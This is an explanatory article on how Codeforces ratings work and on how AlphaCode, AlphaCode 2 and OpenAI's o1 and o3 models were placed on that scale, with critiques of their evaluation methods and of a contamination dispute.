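# Competitive programming ratings and contest percentiles as measures of AI coding systems

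## What is a Codeforces rating, and how does a contest produce one?

Competitive programming is a sport in which people solve algorithmic puzzles by writing short programs against the clock. Much of it takes place on Codeforces, a website that Mike Mirzayanov and other programmers from Saratov State University in Russia started in 2009. Its first contest, in February 2010, had 175 participants, and by 2024 the site had about 1.7 million registered accounts. After every rated contest, the site recalculates each participant's Codeforces rating from their place and the ratings of everyone else in the contest. Programmers use this rating much as chess players use theirs.

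Since 2022, AI laboratories announcing a new model have often said where it would rank among human contestants, either as a Codeforces rating or as a percentile, meaning the share of contestants it would beat. Most of these models never entered a rated contest, so their ratings had to be estimated, and the choices made in estimating them can change the result considerably. Judging those choices requires some knowledge of what a human contestant's rating measures.

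### The contest

Under the default rules Mirzayanov posted on Codeforces, a round lasts two hours and has five problems, though organisers can change both figures. Each problem describes an input and the output that a correct program must produce from it, within limits on running time and memory. All the problems open at the same time. Contestants submit their programs to the judge, a server that runs them on tests the contestants cannot see. During the round, the judge uses only a small part of these tests, called "pretests". It runs the full set after the round ends, and a program that fails any of them earns no points.

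Among people who solve the same problems, speed and accuracy decide the order. The user djm03178, in a 2024 guide to the scoring, gives the formula for a problem that starts at x points, in a contest of d minutes, when someone solves it in minute t after w wrong submissions:

score = max(0.3x, x − ⌊120xt / 250d⌋ − 50w)

In a two-hour round, a 1,000-point problem loses 4 points a minute. Someone who solves it after half an hour, on the second attempt, loses 120 points for time and 50 for the failed attempt, and scores 830. According to the Codeforces table of values, the problem is still worth 520 points at the end of the contest, and the score for a solved problem never drops below 30% of its starting value. Programs that do not compile or that fail the first test carry no penalty.

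Contestants can also try to break each other's programs, which the site calls hacking. They must first lock a problem they have solved, which means they can no longer resubmit it. They can then read the solutions of others in their room of about 40 and submit a test meant to break one. A successful hack adds 100 points to the hacker's score, and a failed one subtracts 50.

The easier rounds, and a series called Educational rounds, use a variant of the rules of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the university team championship. They rank contestants by the number of problems solved and break ties in favor of the lower penalty. The penalty is the sum of the times of the correct submissions, in minutes from the start, plus 10 minutes for every wrong submission before a correct one. A 12-hour hacking phase, open to anyone, follows the contest.

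The rating calculation uses only the order of finish, not the points contestants scored. It excludes anyone who registered but submitted nothing. djm03178 points out that a contestant can therefore try a hard problem first and avoid being rated by not submitting if it goes badly.

### Divisions and titles

Codeforces sets different problems for stronger and weaker users. Division 1 rounds are for users rated 1900 and above and Division 2 rounds for those below 2100, so either can change the rating of a user between 1900 and 2099. Division 3 rounds affect the ratings of users below 1600, and Division 4 rounds those of users below 1400. Some rounds combine Divisions 1 and 2. Stronger users may enter an easier round unofficially, which doesn't affect their ratings.

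Users also carry a title, which changes as their rating passes certain marks:

| Title | Lowest rating for it |
|---|---|
| Newbie | no minimum |
| Pupil | 1200 |
| Specialist | 1400 |
| Expert | 1600 |
| Candidate Master | 1900 |
| Master | 2100 |
| International Master | 2300 |
| Grandmaster | 2400 |
| International Grandmaster | 2600 |
| Legendary Grandmaster | 3000 |
| a title named after the user | 4000 |

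The last row dates from 2024, when MikeMirzayanov created a new rank for Gennady Korotkevich, known on the site as tourist, the first person to reach 4000. Other thresholds have also changed. In the Codeforces table of October 2015, a Legendary Grandmaster needed a rating of 2900 and a Master 2200. Because the thresholds change, a title quoted for an AI system is less precise than the rating itself.

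### From ratings to expected ranks

The scale gets its meaning from one formula, which Codeforces took over from the Elo system in chess. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where "beats" means finishing higher in the standings. Only the difference matters. Dividing P by 1 − P gives the odds, and these simplify to 10^((R_A − R_B)/400). A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1, or a probability of 10/11, about 0.91. A lead of 200 points gives a probability of 0.76, and one of 800 points gives odds of 100 to 1.

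A contest has many more than two people in it, so the site needs an expected rank for each of them. Someone's rank is 1 plus the number of opponents who finish ahead. Each opponent j finishes ahead of contestant i with probability P(j beats i), and the expected value of a count is the sum of the separate probabilities. Hence

expected rank of i = 1 + Σ P(j beats i), summed over all opponents j

Codeforces calls a contestant's expected rank the seed. *Open Codeforces Rating System* (MikeMirzayanov, 2015) gives examples from Round 318 for Division 1. Tourist, rated 3503 before the round, had a seed of about 1.7. Petr Mitrichev, also one of the best contestants in the world, was rated 3029 and had a seed of about 10.7. Even a contestant favoured against every opponent has a seed above 1, because hundreds of small chances of losing add up.

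### The update after a contest

Codeforces made its update rule public in October 2015, in that same post. Suppose a contestant had an expected rank of 100 and came 25th. The calculation begins with the geometric mean of the two ranks, √(100 × 25) = 50. It then searches for the rating R at which this contestant, facing the same opponents, would have had an expected rank of exactly 50. Expected rank falls steadily as the rating rises, so a computer finds R quickly by repeated halving of the interval. Finally the old rating r moves half of the way to R:

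change = (R − r) / 2

The geometric mean lies closer to the better of the two ranks than the ordinary average, which here would be 62.5. It also compares ranks by ratio instead of difference, so coming 1st when expected to come 2nd counts as much as coming 100th when expected to come 200th. *An Elo-based Rating System for Topcoder* (2019), a proposal for an older contest site, uses the ratio directly, measuring performance as log₂(expected rank) − log₂(actual rank). Second place in Round 318 would have given tourist a mean of √(1.7 × 2) ≈ 1.84, worse than his expected rank of 1.7, so he would have lost points.

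In *Thoughts on Codeforces Rating System*, rng_58 (2017) estimates that the latest contest contributes roughly a quarter of a person's new rating. Half of the target rating R comes from the latest result and half from the old rating, and the rating then moves only halfway to R. By the same arithmetic, a person's starting rating still carries about 18% (0.75⁶) of the weight after six contests. rng_58 wanted smaller changes, at least when ratings fall.

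The last step corrects for inflation. The rating changes need not add up to zero, and a surplus in every round would slowly push all ratings up. The site first subtracts the average change from everybody, and then 1 point more, so that the total ends slightly below zero. Next it looks at a group of the highest-rated contestants. If their combined rating still went up, it lowers everyone's change by the group's average gain, up to a limit of 10 points. Mirzayanov chose the size of the group by rule of thumb. *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (2021), which proposes an alternative with a firmer statistical basis, calls such corrections "ad hoc heuristics" and notes that the Codeforces system has no Bayesian justification. This criticism seems fair, since the system is designed to give 10-to-1 odds at a 400-point difference, but the update rule doesn't guarantee those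 odds across the whole scale.

A published rating can also change, because the site rolls back and recalculates rounds after it identifies cheaters, sometimes late. In *When will the ratings of problems and cheaters be calculated?*, jerrywang0916 (2026) counted 3,462 cheaters who were still gaining rating in May 2026, 36 days after the first of the rounds in question.

### A contest of six players

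A small example shows the whole rule. Six players rated 2200, 2000, 1800, 1600, 1400 and 1200 enter a contest. The 1600-rated player wins, and the other five finish in order of rating, from highest to lowest.

For the winner, the probabilities that each opponent would finish ahead are 0.969, 0.909, 0.760, 0.240 and 0.091, from the strongest opponent to the weakest. They sum to 2.97, so the expected rank was 3.97. The actual rank was 1, and the geometric mean is √3.97 = 1.99. Against these five opponents a player would need a rating of 2153 to have an expected rank of 1.99. Half of the distance from 1600 to 2153 is 277 points. The same steps for everyone give the following:

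| Old rating | Expected rank | Actual rank | Geometric mean | Matching rating R | Change before correction | New rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2200 | 1.37 | 2 | 1.66 | 2073 | −64 | 2135 |
| 2000 | 2.13 | 3 | 2.53 | 1870 | −65 | 1934 |
| 1800 | 3.03 | 4 | 3.48 | 1664 | −68 | 1731 |
| 1600 | 3.97 | 1 | 1.99 | 2153 | +277 | 1876 |
| 1400 | 4.87 | 5 | 4.93 | 1376 | −12 | 1387 |
| 1200 | 5.63 | 6 | 5.81 | 1064 | −68 | 1131 |

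The changes happen to sum to almost zero, so the first correction subtracts about 1 point from each player. With so few players, the top group can be the whole field, in which case the second correction has no effect. The winner ends up at 1876, still below two of the players who finished behind. The winner will lose most of the gain over the next few contests if the win was luck, and will need several more good results to reach the right rating if it was skill.

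### New accounts

Under the scheme that MikeMirzayanov announced in 2020, a new account displays a rating of 0, but Codeforces uses a working rating of 1400 in its calculations because the newcomer has no record. After each of the first six contests, Codeforces adds the real change plus a fixed bonus to the displayed rating. The bonuses are 500, 350, 250, 150, 100 and 50, which add up to 1400, so the two ratings are equal after the sixth contest. For example, someone who loses 57 points in a first contest has a working rating of 1343 and a displayed rating of 443.

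Mirzayanov wanted to improve morale and discourage duplicate accounts. Under the old rules, beginners started at 1500 and then saw their rating drop, and anyone below 1500 could get a better rating by registering again. Mirzayanov said at the time that the site's data interface would contain the displayed ratings, and that adding a field for the working ones was probably a good idea. Users were still asking for that field years later. An analyst who uses the displayed ratings will treat many newcomers as far weaker than their working ratings indicate, give too little credit for finishing ahead of them, and so estimate too low a rating. The error should be small for a strong system, which would be expected to beat nearly all newcomers under either rating.

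### Problem ratings

Codeforces rates problems on the same scale as contestants. When it introduced problem ratings, Mirzayanov explained that a contestant whose rating equals a problem's has about an even chance of solving it during a typical round. The chance is 0.75 for a contestant rated 200 points above the problem and 0.9 for one rated 400 points above. This is the Elo formula again, with the problem as the opponent, so a 1600-rated contestant should solve a 2000-rated problem about one time in eleven.

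Codeforces calculates problem ratings from results during the contest and ignores later submissions, so the ratings depend partly on who tries each problem and how much time they have. In 2020 MikeMirzayanov admitted that the hardest problems of Division 3 rounds were often rated too high, because strong unofficial entrants had skipped them and the formula had counted that as failure. tem_shett (2020), in *Setting problem difficulties*, had complained about one such problem rated 2600. Mirzayanov changed the formula and recalculated the archive, without claiming that the result was perfect, and readers continued to find odd cases. One pointed to a problem rated 3700 that about 130 people had solved. Another replied that nobody had solved it during the contest, probably because six other problems came before it and time ran out.

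A problem's rating describes how hard it was to solve during the contest, when contestants had limited time and other problems to work on. The same problem can be much easier on its own and without time pressure, which matters when the rating is used to assess AI systems.

### Rating a system that never entered

There are three ways to put an AI system on this scale without entering it in rated contests.

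One way to rate an AI system is to replay the site's own updates. The analyst gives the system a starting rating, has it attempt a past contest, works out where it would have finished, applies the update rule and carries the new rating into the next contest. DeepMind's AlphaCode got its rating this way in 2022. The arithmetic is easy to reproduce because the rule is public and programmers have written their own versions, such as the Haskell module *Codeforces.Virtual.RatingCalculator* on Hackage. The inputs are harder to settle. A place in the standings depends on submission times and wrong submissions, so the analyst must decide what submission time to assign each of the system's answers. The order of the contests also matters because the latest ones weigh most, and after only a few contests the starting rating still affects the result.

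Another way is to fit a single rating to all the results at once, which is roughly what OpenAI did for its models o1 and o3. The analyst treats the human ratings as known and finds the rating R that makes the system's ranks most likely. If each pairing of the system with a human counts as an independent win or loss under the Elo formula, the slope of the log-likelihood in R is proportional to the system's actual wins minus its expected wins. The best fit is therefore the R at which the two are equal, which is also where the expected ranks add up to the same total as the actual ranks. The result doesn't depend on a starting rating or the order of the contests. But the method assumes that the system's ability is the same in every contest. The pairings also aren't independent, since a contestant who misreads one problem loses to hundreds of people at once, and error margins that ignore this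 will be too narrow. A system that won every contest would have no finite best-fit rating.

The two methods can disagree about the same performance. In the six-player contest, the 2200-rated player came second. The site's rule lowers that player's rating only to 2135, because it keeps most of the old rating. A fit to this one result gives 1961, the rating at which a player would be expected to finish second. The gap should shrink over many contests, but the site's rule still gives players with uneven results a higher rating than the fit does, because it uses a geometric mean.

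The remaining method, common among outside testers, needs no standings. The analyst gives the system a set of problems with known ratings and finds the rating R at which the expected number of solutions equals the actual number. Suppose the set has ten problems rated 1600, ten rated 2000 and ten rated 2400, and the system solves nine, five and one of them, for a total of 15. A contestant rated 2000 would be expected to solve 9.1, 5 and 0.9, which also adds up to 15, so the estimate is 2000. This method takes little work and doesn't require the analyst to invent submission times. However, it relies on the assumption that problem ratings earned under contest conditions still hold outside them. People in a contest fail many problems because they never had time to read them, which can't happen to a system that gets the full time for each problem. Unless the tester imposes a comparable limit,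 the estimate will tend to be too high.

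## How were AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2 placed among human contestants?

DeepMind announced AlphaCode in February 2022 as the first AI system to reach a competitive level in programming contests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) estimated its Codeforces rating at 1238 and its average ranking as the top 54.3% of entrants, which means it beat about 46% of them. Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) estimated that AlphaCode 2 beat 85% of entrants. Both teams ran their systems on past contests, not live ones, and worked out where they would have finished. They did this in different ways, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

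### From a million samples to ten submissions

AlphaCode wrote many candidate programs, called samples, and then picked a few to submit. Its largest language model had 41 billion parameters. The team trained it first on 715 gigabytes of public code from GitHub, and then on about 13,000 past contest problems with correct and incorrect human solutions. The model could write up to a million samples for each new problem. To make them varied, the team had it write half in Python and half in C++, and gave it a random difficulty rating and random hints about the type of algorithm each time.

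Nearly all of these samples were wrong. To select from them, AlphaCode first filtered them using the worked examples that every problem statement contains. *Backspace*, a problem rated 1500 that AlphaCode solved, asks whether someone typing one string could end up with another by pressing backspace instead of typing some of the letters. Its example has four cases, with the answers yes, no, no and yes. AlphaCode ran every sample on the example and discarded those that gave any other answers. This removed about 99% of the samples, which still left thousands for many problems. On about 10% of problems, no sample passed. Passing is weak evidence of correctness for a problem like *Backspace*, because a program that guessed at random would get all four answers right one time in 16.

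DeepMind trained a separate model to write new test inputs for a problem, without their correct outputs. Programs that produced the same outputs on all of these inputs probably worked in the same way. AlphaCode therefore clustered up to 8,192 of the remaining samples by their outputs on 50 such inputs, then submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest. A large cluster is more likely to be correct because correct programs tend to produce the same outputs, while programs can be wrong in many ways. In an experiment with a smaller model and 100,000 samples per problem, clustering raised the share of problems solved from 21.5% to 24.1%.

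Li and colleagues limited AlphaCode to 10 submissions per problem to imitate the penalty that discourages people from guessing. Codeforces has no such limit. For the problems it solved within the limit, AlphaCode needed 2.4 submissions on average.

Davis (2022), in *A short comment on AlphaCode*, called the system astonishing but noted that it depended completely on the examples supplied with each problem. Without them, people could solve most contest problems with a little more work, but Davis expected AlphaCode's success rate to fall by a factor of about 100. Contestants get the same examples, so relying on them was within the rules, but it makes AlphaCode's place among contestants a poor guide to its performance on programming tasks that come without any. Davis also objected to a headline that attributed to DeepMind the claim that AlphaCode was as good as an average programmer. DeepMind's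 *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022) had compared it only with the median competitor.

### Ten contests in December 2021

DeepMind tested AlphaCode on all ten Codeforces contests held from 1 to 28 December 2021 that had more than 5,000 participants. Including every contest above a fixed size left little room to pick favourable ones. The training data ended on 14 July 2021, so the model could not have seen the problems or their solutions. With permission from Codeforces, the team submitted AlphaCode's programs from three accounts after the contests ended. The site's judge ran them on its full set of hidden tests, which was stricter than DeepMind's own test collection. DeepMind's tests sometimes accepted programs that were wrong or too slow.

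The team also had to assume when AlphaCode would submit its answers. It simulated AlphaCode drawing samples throughout a two-hour contest on 7,500 of Google's AI chips and submitting one program after 12 minutes, five after 60 minutes and the rest after 108 minutes. AlphaCode could submit sooner if enough samples had already passed the examples. The simulation added two minutes for clustering, so an answer from the last batch counted as arriving 110 minutes into the contest. The team then applied each contest's scoring rules and looked up where the resulting score would have placed on the official scoreboard.

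Submitting after the contests ended gave AlphaCode one advantage over live contestants. Some problems accept several correct outputs, and the example may show an unusual one. For these problems, the team replaced the example output with the one that most human solutions produced, which nobody could have known during the contest. Li and colleagues describe the advantage as slight, but it affected about five of the 23 problems AlphaCode solved, a total that includes those that took more than 10 submissions.

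The table gives the results with the limit of 10 submissions. The share of entrants beaten is the average of three runs of the evaluation.

| Contest number | Entrants beaten | Problems solved in each run | Highest problem rating solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1591 | 55.7% | 2, 2, 2 | 900 |
| 1608 | 53.7% | 1, 1, 1 | 800 |
| 1613 | 33.9% | 1, 2, 2 | 1200 |
| 1615 | 37.6% | 1, 1, 1 | 800 |
| 1617 | 26.1% | 1, 1, 1 | 900 |
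| 1618 | 47.8% | 3, 4, 3 | 1700 |
| 1619 | 52.7% | 2, 2, 2 | 800 |
| 1620 | 36.7% | 1, 2, 1 | 1000 |
| 1622 | 33.8% | 1, 1, 2 | 1000 |
| 1623 | 79.1% | 2, 2, 2 | 1100 |
| Average | 45.7% | | |

AlphaCode usually solved one or two easy problems per contest. Of the 19 problems it solved within the submission limit in at least one run, 15 were rated 1000 or less, and the hardest was rated 1700. Li and colleagues also mention a problem rated 1800, but AlphaCode needed 92 submissions to solve it.

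AlphaCode beat an average of 45.7% of entrants over ten contests, with results ranging from 26% to 79%. Because of this variation, the average has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. DeepMind's description of AlphaCode as roughly a median competitor is therefore fair, although its average is slightly below the median.

When AlphaCode solved so few problems, small differences in time and wrong submissions could greatly change the share of entrants it beat. In contest 1615, it solved only the easiest problem in every run. In the first run, it took 10 minutes and four wrong submissions, and beat 9% of entrants. In the second, it solved the problem on its first attempt after 2 minutes, and beat 53%. Over all ten contests, it beat 40% of entrants in the first run, 49% in the second and 48% in the third. The later runs reused the samples from the first, in a different order and with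 new test inputs for clustering, so they don't show how much the results would vary with new samples or a retrained model.

A contest percentile also depends on who else takes part. One user's Codeforces history shows finishes of 7,112th and 9,948th in the Division 3 rounds of 14 and 20 December, so both rounds were large enough to be in the test. BledDest (2021), announcing the round of 14 December, described its eight problems as mostly suited to people rated below 1600, though stronger users could enter unofficially. AlphaCode solved more problems in this round, contest 1618, than in any other, but it beat slightly less than half of the field, presumably because many others had solved the easy problems too. In contest 1608, solving a single problem after 2 minutes was enough to beat 54% of the field.

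### How the team arrived at 1238

The team calculated a rating from these places by applying the site's rating updates for the ten contests in order. It did this for each of the three runs and averaged the final ratings. The result, 1238, corresponds to the title of Pupil.

The team used its own version of the update rule, so it checked the program by recalculating real participants' ratings, which came within 15 points of the official ones. This is good evidence that the arithmetic was right, but the contest placements used in the calculation still depended on the assumed timetable.

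After ten contests, the starting rating carries only about 6% of the weight, so starting 100 points higher would raise the final rating by about 6 points. The order of the contests matters more, because AlphaCode had by far its best result in the last one, contest 1623 on 28 December. The same results in a different order would probably have produced a lower rating.

People on the site had a similar impression of its strength. On the day of the announcement, Una_Shem guessed that AlphaCode's accounts would be rated about 1300 if they took part in real contests. One of the most popular replies was "AI is such a noob". Mirzayanov was more impressed. In a statement DeepMind published, he said the results had exceeded his expectations and compared AlphaCode to "a promising new competitor". He had been sceptical because even simple contest problems often require inventing an algorithm as well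 as writing the code.

### Why AlphaCode beat both 46% and 72%

AlphaCode's rating of 1238 was higher than the ratings of 72% of users who had entered at least one contest in the previous six months. Across the ten contests, however, AlphaCode beat an average of 46% of contestants. The percentages differ because the contest average counts people once for each of the ten contests they entered, while the rating percentile counts every active user once.

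Li and colleagues suggest that higher-rated users compete more regularly, which would make them a larger share of the entrants in a contest than of active users. An example shows how large this effect would have to be. Of 1,000 active users, 720 are rated below AlphaCode and 280 above it. Suppose that 10% of the lower-rated group and 30% of the higher-rated group enter a contest, and that everyone finishes in order of rating. Then 72 lower-rated and 84 higher-rated users take part, and AlphaCode beats 72 of the 156, or 46%. The explanation therefore requires higher-rated users to enter about three times as often as lower-rated ones. That seems plausible, because many people try one or two contests and then leave.

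Codeforces displays low ratings for new accounts, which may have added to the difference. If the comparison used these displayed ratings instead of the working ratings, it would have counted many newcomers as weaker than AlphaCode even though they were about as good or better.

DeepMind used the less favorable contest percentile in its announcement. Both figures compare AlphaCode with people who enter programming contests, and Li and colleagues stress that these are a small, self-selected group of programmers.

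### AlphaCode 2

AlphaCode 2 followed the same steps with stronger models. The team started with Gemini Pro, one of Google's general-purpose language models, and trained it further on about 15,000 contest problems and 30 million human programs. This produced several models with different settings, which together wrote up to a million samples per problem, now only in C++. Filtering removed about 95% of them and left an average of 50,000. AlphaCode 2 then kept the ten largest clusters. A second version of Gemini Pro estimated each remaining program's chance of being correct, and the system submitted the highest-scoring one from each cluster until it solved the problem or ran out of candidates. With about 100 samples per problem, AlphaCode 2 did as well as AlphaCode had with a million.

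Google DeepMind tested AlphaCode 2 on 77 problems from 12 contests, each with more than 8,000 participants. The contests were either Division 2 or Divisions 1 and 2 combined. AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of the problems, or about 33, and the original AlphaCode solved 25%. When a person specified extra properties for filtering AlphaCode 2's samples, the two together scored above the 90th percentile. The team described the contests as recent but didn't list them or explain why it chose them.

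The AlphaCode 2 evaluation also used a different ranking method. For AlphaCode, the team averaged the system's percentiles from ten contests. For AlphaCode 2, the team divided each contestant's score by the best human score in the same contest, giving a scale from 0 to 1. It then averaged over the 12 contests to get a single curve relating score to percentile. The team simulated AlphaCode 2 working through the problems from easiest to hardest and finishing the last at the two-hour mark, averaged the system's normalised scores, and read its percentile off the curve. AlphaCode 2 is at about 87% on the graph, but the text gives the more cautious figure of the 85th percentile.

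Averaging a system's scores and then converting the result to a percentile can give a higher figure than averaging its percentiles. Suppose that in each of two contests a normalised score of 0.1 beats 50% of entrants, 0.3 beats 90% and 0.5 beats 98%. A system that scores 0.1 in one and 0.5 in the other has an average percentile of 74, but its average score of 0.3 corresponds to the 90th percentile. The results differ because the percentile rises quickly at low scores and slowly at high ones, as expected when most entrants solve only a few problems. The difference is largest for systems with uneven results, such as AlphaCode 2, which beat more than 99.5% of entrants in its best two contests. Some of the apparent improvement since AlphaCode may come from the new method, but the published figures are not enough to tell how much it added to AlphaCode 2's percentile.

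Google DeepMind said that AlphaCode 2 ranked "just between" Expert and Candidate Master, but didn't publish a rating for it. The boundary between these titles is a rating of 1900.

### A reconstruction from the public accounts

The programs that AlphaCode 2 submitted were visible on Codeforces, and users soon identified its accounts. The machine learning engineer Horace He, who posts there as Chilli, used their submissions to work out the missing rating. The accounts had submitted to the same 12 contests repeatedly, mostly between the middle of October and November 2023. Chilli took one complete run from the evening of 25 October and recorded which problems the accounts had solved and how many wrong programs they had submitted first. Chilli then added time penalties, assuming that the answers were spread through the contest, and looked up the rating that matched each score. In one contest,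 three solved problems and a penalty of 118 matched a rating of 1104.

The average over 11 of the 12 contests was 1630, which Chilli rounded to about 1650 in the summary. This is a reconstruction by hand from public traces, but two findings support it. The run solved 43% of the problems, the same share that Google DeepMind reported. Chilli also checked whether the run might have used a weaker version of the system, and found only two problems that any of the accounts had solved and this run had not.

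A rating of 1650 is about 400 points above the original AlphaCode's and within the Expert range, but 250 points below the Candidate Master boundary. Under the Elo formula, someone rated 1900 would finish ahead of someone rated 1650 about 81% of the time. The description "just between" Expert and Candidate Master therefore looks generous, unless it only means that AlphaCode 2 was somewhere in the Expert range. The 85th percentile may still be right, since it describes the entrants to these contests.

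Eleven of the 12 contests were Division 2 rounds, and the other combined both divisions. Users rated 2100 or above can enter Division 2 rounds only unofficially, so beating 85% of the official field there is easier than beating 85% in a contest open to everyone. One of the 11, contest 1814, was an Educational round from April 2023 that Codeforces declared unrated partway through, after server failures and an error in one of the problems. Chilli suspected that many people then stopped trying, which would have made it easier for AlphaCode 2 to place well.

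Chilli also found the rest of the selection odd because the newest contest was from June, several months before the evaluation, and the contests weren't consecutive. The team used contests 1841 and 1845 but skipped 1844. This doesn't prove that the team chose contests that suited AlphaCode 2, but it gave no selection rule that outsiders could check. The AlphaCode team, by contrast, used every large contest in a month.

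The reconstruction also shows how uneven the system was. In Codeforces Round 880, AlphaCode 2's score matched a rating of 2196, but contestants who solved the same problems had results as low as 1640, and the difference came entirely from speed. AlphaCode 2 also never solved one problem rated only 1200, despite many attempts. Chilli guessed that the problem's examples gave too little information for filtering to work, a weakness Davis had described in the original AlphaCode. But AlphaCode 2 did solve a problem rated 3200, which only 21 people had solved during the contest. The next-hardest problems it solved were rated 2200, 2100, 1800 and 1700, and the rest were rated 1600 or below.

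### The dispute over the hardest problem

The problem rated 3200, *The Maximum Prefix*, appeared in Google's promotional video for the new model. It came from CodeTON Round 4, the one combined contest. AlphaCode 2 solved it on the first submission but needed seven attempts at a much easier problem in the same contest. Several Codeforces users suspected contamination, meaning that the solution was in the training data. The organisers had published an explanation with sample code about six months before the test. AlphaCode 2's program had nearly the same loops as the published code, with similar variable names and formatting, while several human solutions from the contest looked quite different. Other users thought the correct solution was so short that many programs were bound to look alike.

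Rémi Leblond, one of the leads of the AlphaCode 2 team, replied that the model had never seen the problem, its solutions or the explanation. The contest data used in the later stage of training ended well before the round. The team had also searched the data from the earlier stage and found no trace of the problem, and the model couldn't solve it after that stage alone. Even the finished system rarely wrote a correct program for it. Correct samples were several orders of magnitude rarer than for problems in the training set, which AlphaCode 2 solved nearly 100% of the time. Leblond said the first submission succeeded because the example in the problem statement was unusually thorough, which let the filter remove almost every wrong program. The submissions resembled one another because they all came from the same cluster.

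The best evidence against memorisation is that correct samples were rare, because a model that had memorised a solution should have produced it often. Outsiders couldn't verify this, though, since Google didn't release the training data or the samples. Many users asked the team to enter AlphaCode 2 in live contests, where nobody could have seen the problems beforehand. Chilli also wanted a live evaluation, but assumed the results were accurate in order to estimate the rating.

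The dispute barely affects the share of problems solved. If the disputed problem is not counted as solved, AlphaCode 2 solved about 32 of the 77 problems, or 42% instead of 43%. The dispute could affect the ranking more, because such a hard problem is worth many points and its contest makes up a twelfth of the average score.

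## How did OpenAI arrive at its ratings for o1 and o3?

OpenAI began publishing Codeforces ratings for its own models in September 2024, nine months after the report on AlphaCode 2. The first set came out with o1, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The highest rating, 2724, belongs to o1's successor, o3. OpenAI didn't explain how it arrived at the ratings until February 2025, when it published a paper listing o3's result on every test problem.

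### The published ratings

The first four ratings in the table come from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1.

| Model | Published | Estimated rating | Share of people beaten, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | September 2024 | 808 | 11% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 1258 | 62% |
| o1 | September 2024 | 1673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi | September 2024 | 1807 | 93% |
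| o1-ioi, best selection step | February 2025 | 2214 | 98% |
| o3 | February 2025 | 2724 | 99.8% |

GPT-4o was OpenAI's general chat model at the time, and o1-preview was an early version of o1 that the public could use immediately. OpenAI made o1-ioi by training o1 further on programming for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. Better ways of choosing which programs to submit raised o1-ioi's rating from 1807 to 2092 and then to 2214.

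OpenAI announced o3 in a video on 20 December 2024, with a chart that rated o3 at 2727 and o1 at 1891 instead of the earlier 1673. In a Codeforces thread that Qingyu started that day, users guessed that the higher o1 rating belonged to o1-ioi or to a version of o1 with more computing time. The second guess is plausible, but OpenAI had said in September that it tested o1 at the maximum setting unless it stated otherwise. The February paper gave o1 a rating of 1673 again. The paper's rating for o3, 2724, is 1,051 points above 1673 but only 833 above 1891, so the improvement looks larger with the lower o1 rating.

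### What contestants wanted to know

The September announcement had one short paragraph on Codeforces. OpenAI said that it had simulated contests, that its evaluations "closely matched competition rules", and that each model could make 10 submissions per problem. It didn't name the contests or explain how it timed the answers and turned the results into ratings.

sberens copied the paragraph to Codeforces, where contestants quickly noticed the gaps. One asked what "simulation" meant, and whether o1 had attempted recent contests with new problems. The same user wanted to know whether OpenAI had kept the site's problems and solutions out of the training data. Another asked about the editorials, the explanations that organisers publish after a round. A third pointed out that OpenAI's source for the percentiles was a Codeforces post about five years old. Several said they would believe the ratings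 only after seeing o1 perform at that level in live contests.

The results were also hard to reconcile with users' experience of the models. piaoyun (2024), in *An iterating AI-solving framework may boost o1's cheating ability on Codeforces*, admitted to having no idea how OpenAI had run its tests. According to piaoyun, users had found that o1 could solve a problem rated 2700 and still fail some rated 800. Under the Elo formula, someone rated 1673 would solve a 2700-rated problem about once in 370 attempts and would almost never fail one rated 800.

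After OpenAI announced o3, a user in Qingyu's thread noted that the slowest version of o1 took about three minutes per answer, and guessed from the difference in price that o3 would be 40 to 100 times slower. At that speed, a single problem would take two to five hours, and a contest lasts three hours at most. Another user replied that o3 must do much of its work in parallel.

The most careful early analysis, raoxj's *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models* (2024), appeared the day after the announcement. Solving a problem early in a round earns more points, so raoxj suspected that a very fast system could reach 2727 without solving problems anywhere near that rating. To test this, raoxj found the score that matched a performance of about 2727 in each of eight recent Division 1 or combined rounds, then counted how many problems a system would need for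 that score if it started with the easiest and solved each one within a minute at the first attempt.

In Codeforces Round 990 for Division 1, the target was 2,492 points. A system could average that score by always solving every problem up to the one rated 1600 and solving the next, rated 2100, 83% of the time. The other two Division 1-only rounds gave similar results. raoxj concluded that a rating of 2727 might reflect the reasoning skill of a contestant rated around 2200 or 2300, which would still be extremely impressive. The calculation was sound, but it depended on OpenAI giving its model credit for nearly instant answers, and nobody outside the company knew whether it had.

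### The twelve contests

The February paper answered most of these questions for o3. OpenAI tested it on 12 past contests held between 23 December 2023 and 30 August 2024. The paper called them all Division 1 contests, but eight combined both divisions, so they had many weaker entrants and several easy problems.

OpenAI ran o3's programs on the full set of tests for each problem, using its own servers. It confirmed that this closely matched the Codeforces judge, partly by submitting solutions to the hardest problems on the site by hand. As in the AlphaCode evaluation, o3 solved a problem if any of 10 submissions passed. This gave it a small advantage over people, who learn during the round only whether a program passes the pretests. A person may think a problem is solved, move on, and lose the points after the contest, while o3 would have learned of the failure and tried again. According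 to OpenAI, pretests in Division 1 are usually strong enough that this rarely matters. The results support that, since o3 solved 62 of its 73 problems with its first submission, so the advantage could have affected at most 11.

During training, OpenAI had monitored progress with a different set, made up mainly of Division 2 problems. It built the Division 1 set once o3 was doing very well on that earlier set. OpenAI had a good reason to change tests, although doing so after seeing good results can be a warning sign. Someone rated 2724 should finish ahead of a 2000-rated opponent about 98.5% of the time, so results against a Division 2 field do little to show whether a system deserves 2500 or 2900. The new test was also harder, and OpenAI had not been using it to guide training.

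It is less clear how OpenAI chose the contests. OpenAI said it included every Division 1 problem it had access to at the time from after o3's training cut-off, with one exception. But it didn't say what limited its access, and the list has no contest from February or July 2024. Readers can't check the list against a simple rule, as they can with AlphaCode's ten contests.

OpenAI left out one contest because it included an interactive problem, which was inconvenient to grade. In an interactive problem, a program must exchange messages with the judge instead of reading all its input at the start. OpenAI could have kept the contest and counted that problem as unsolved, which would have been stricter on o3. The effect of leaving out one contest depends on how OpenAI calculated the rating.

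### Fitting one rating to twelve ranks

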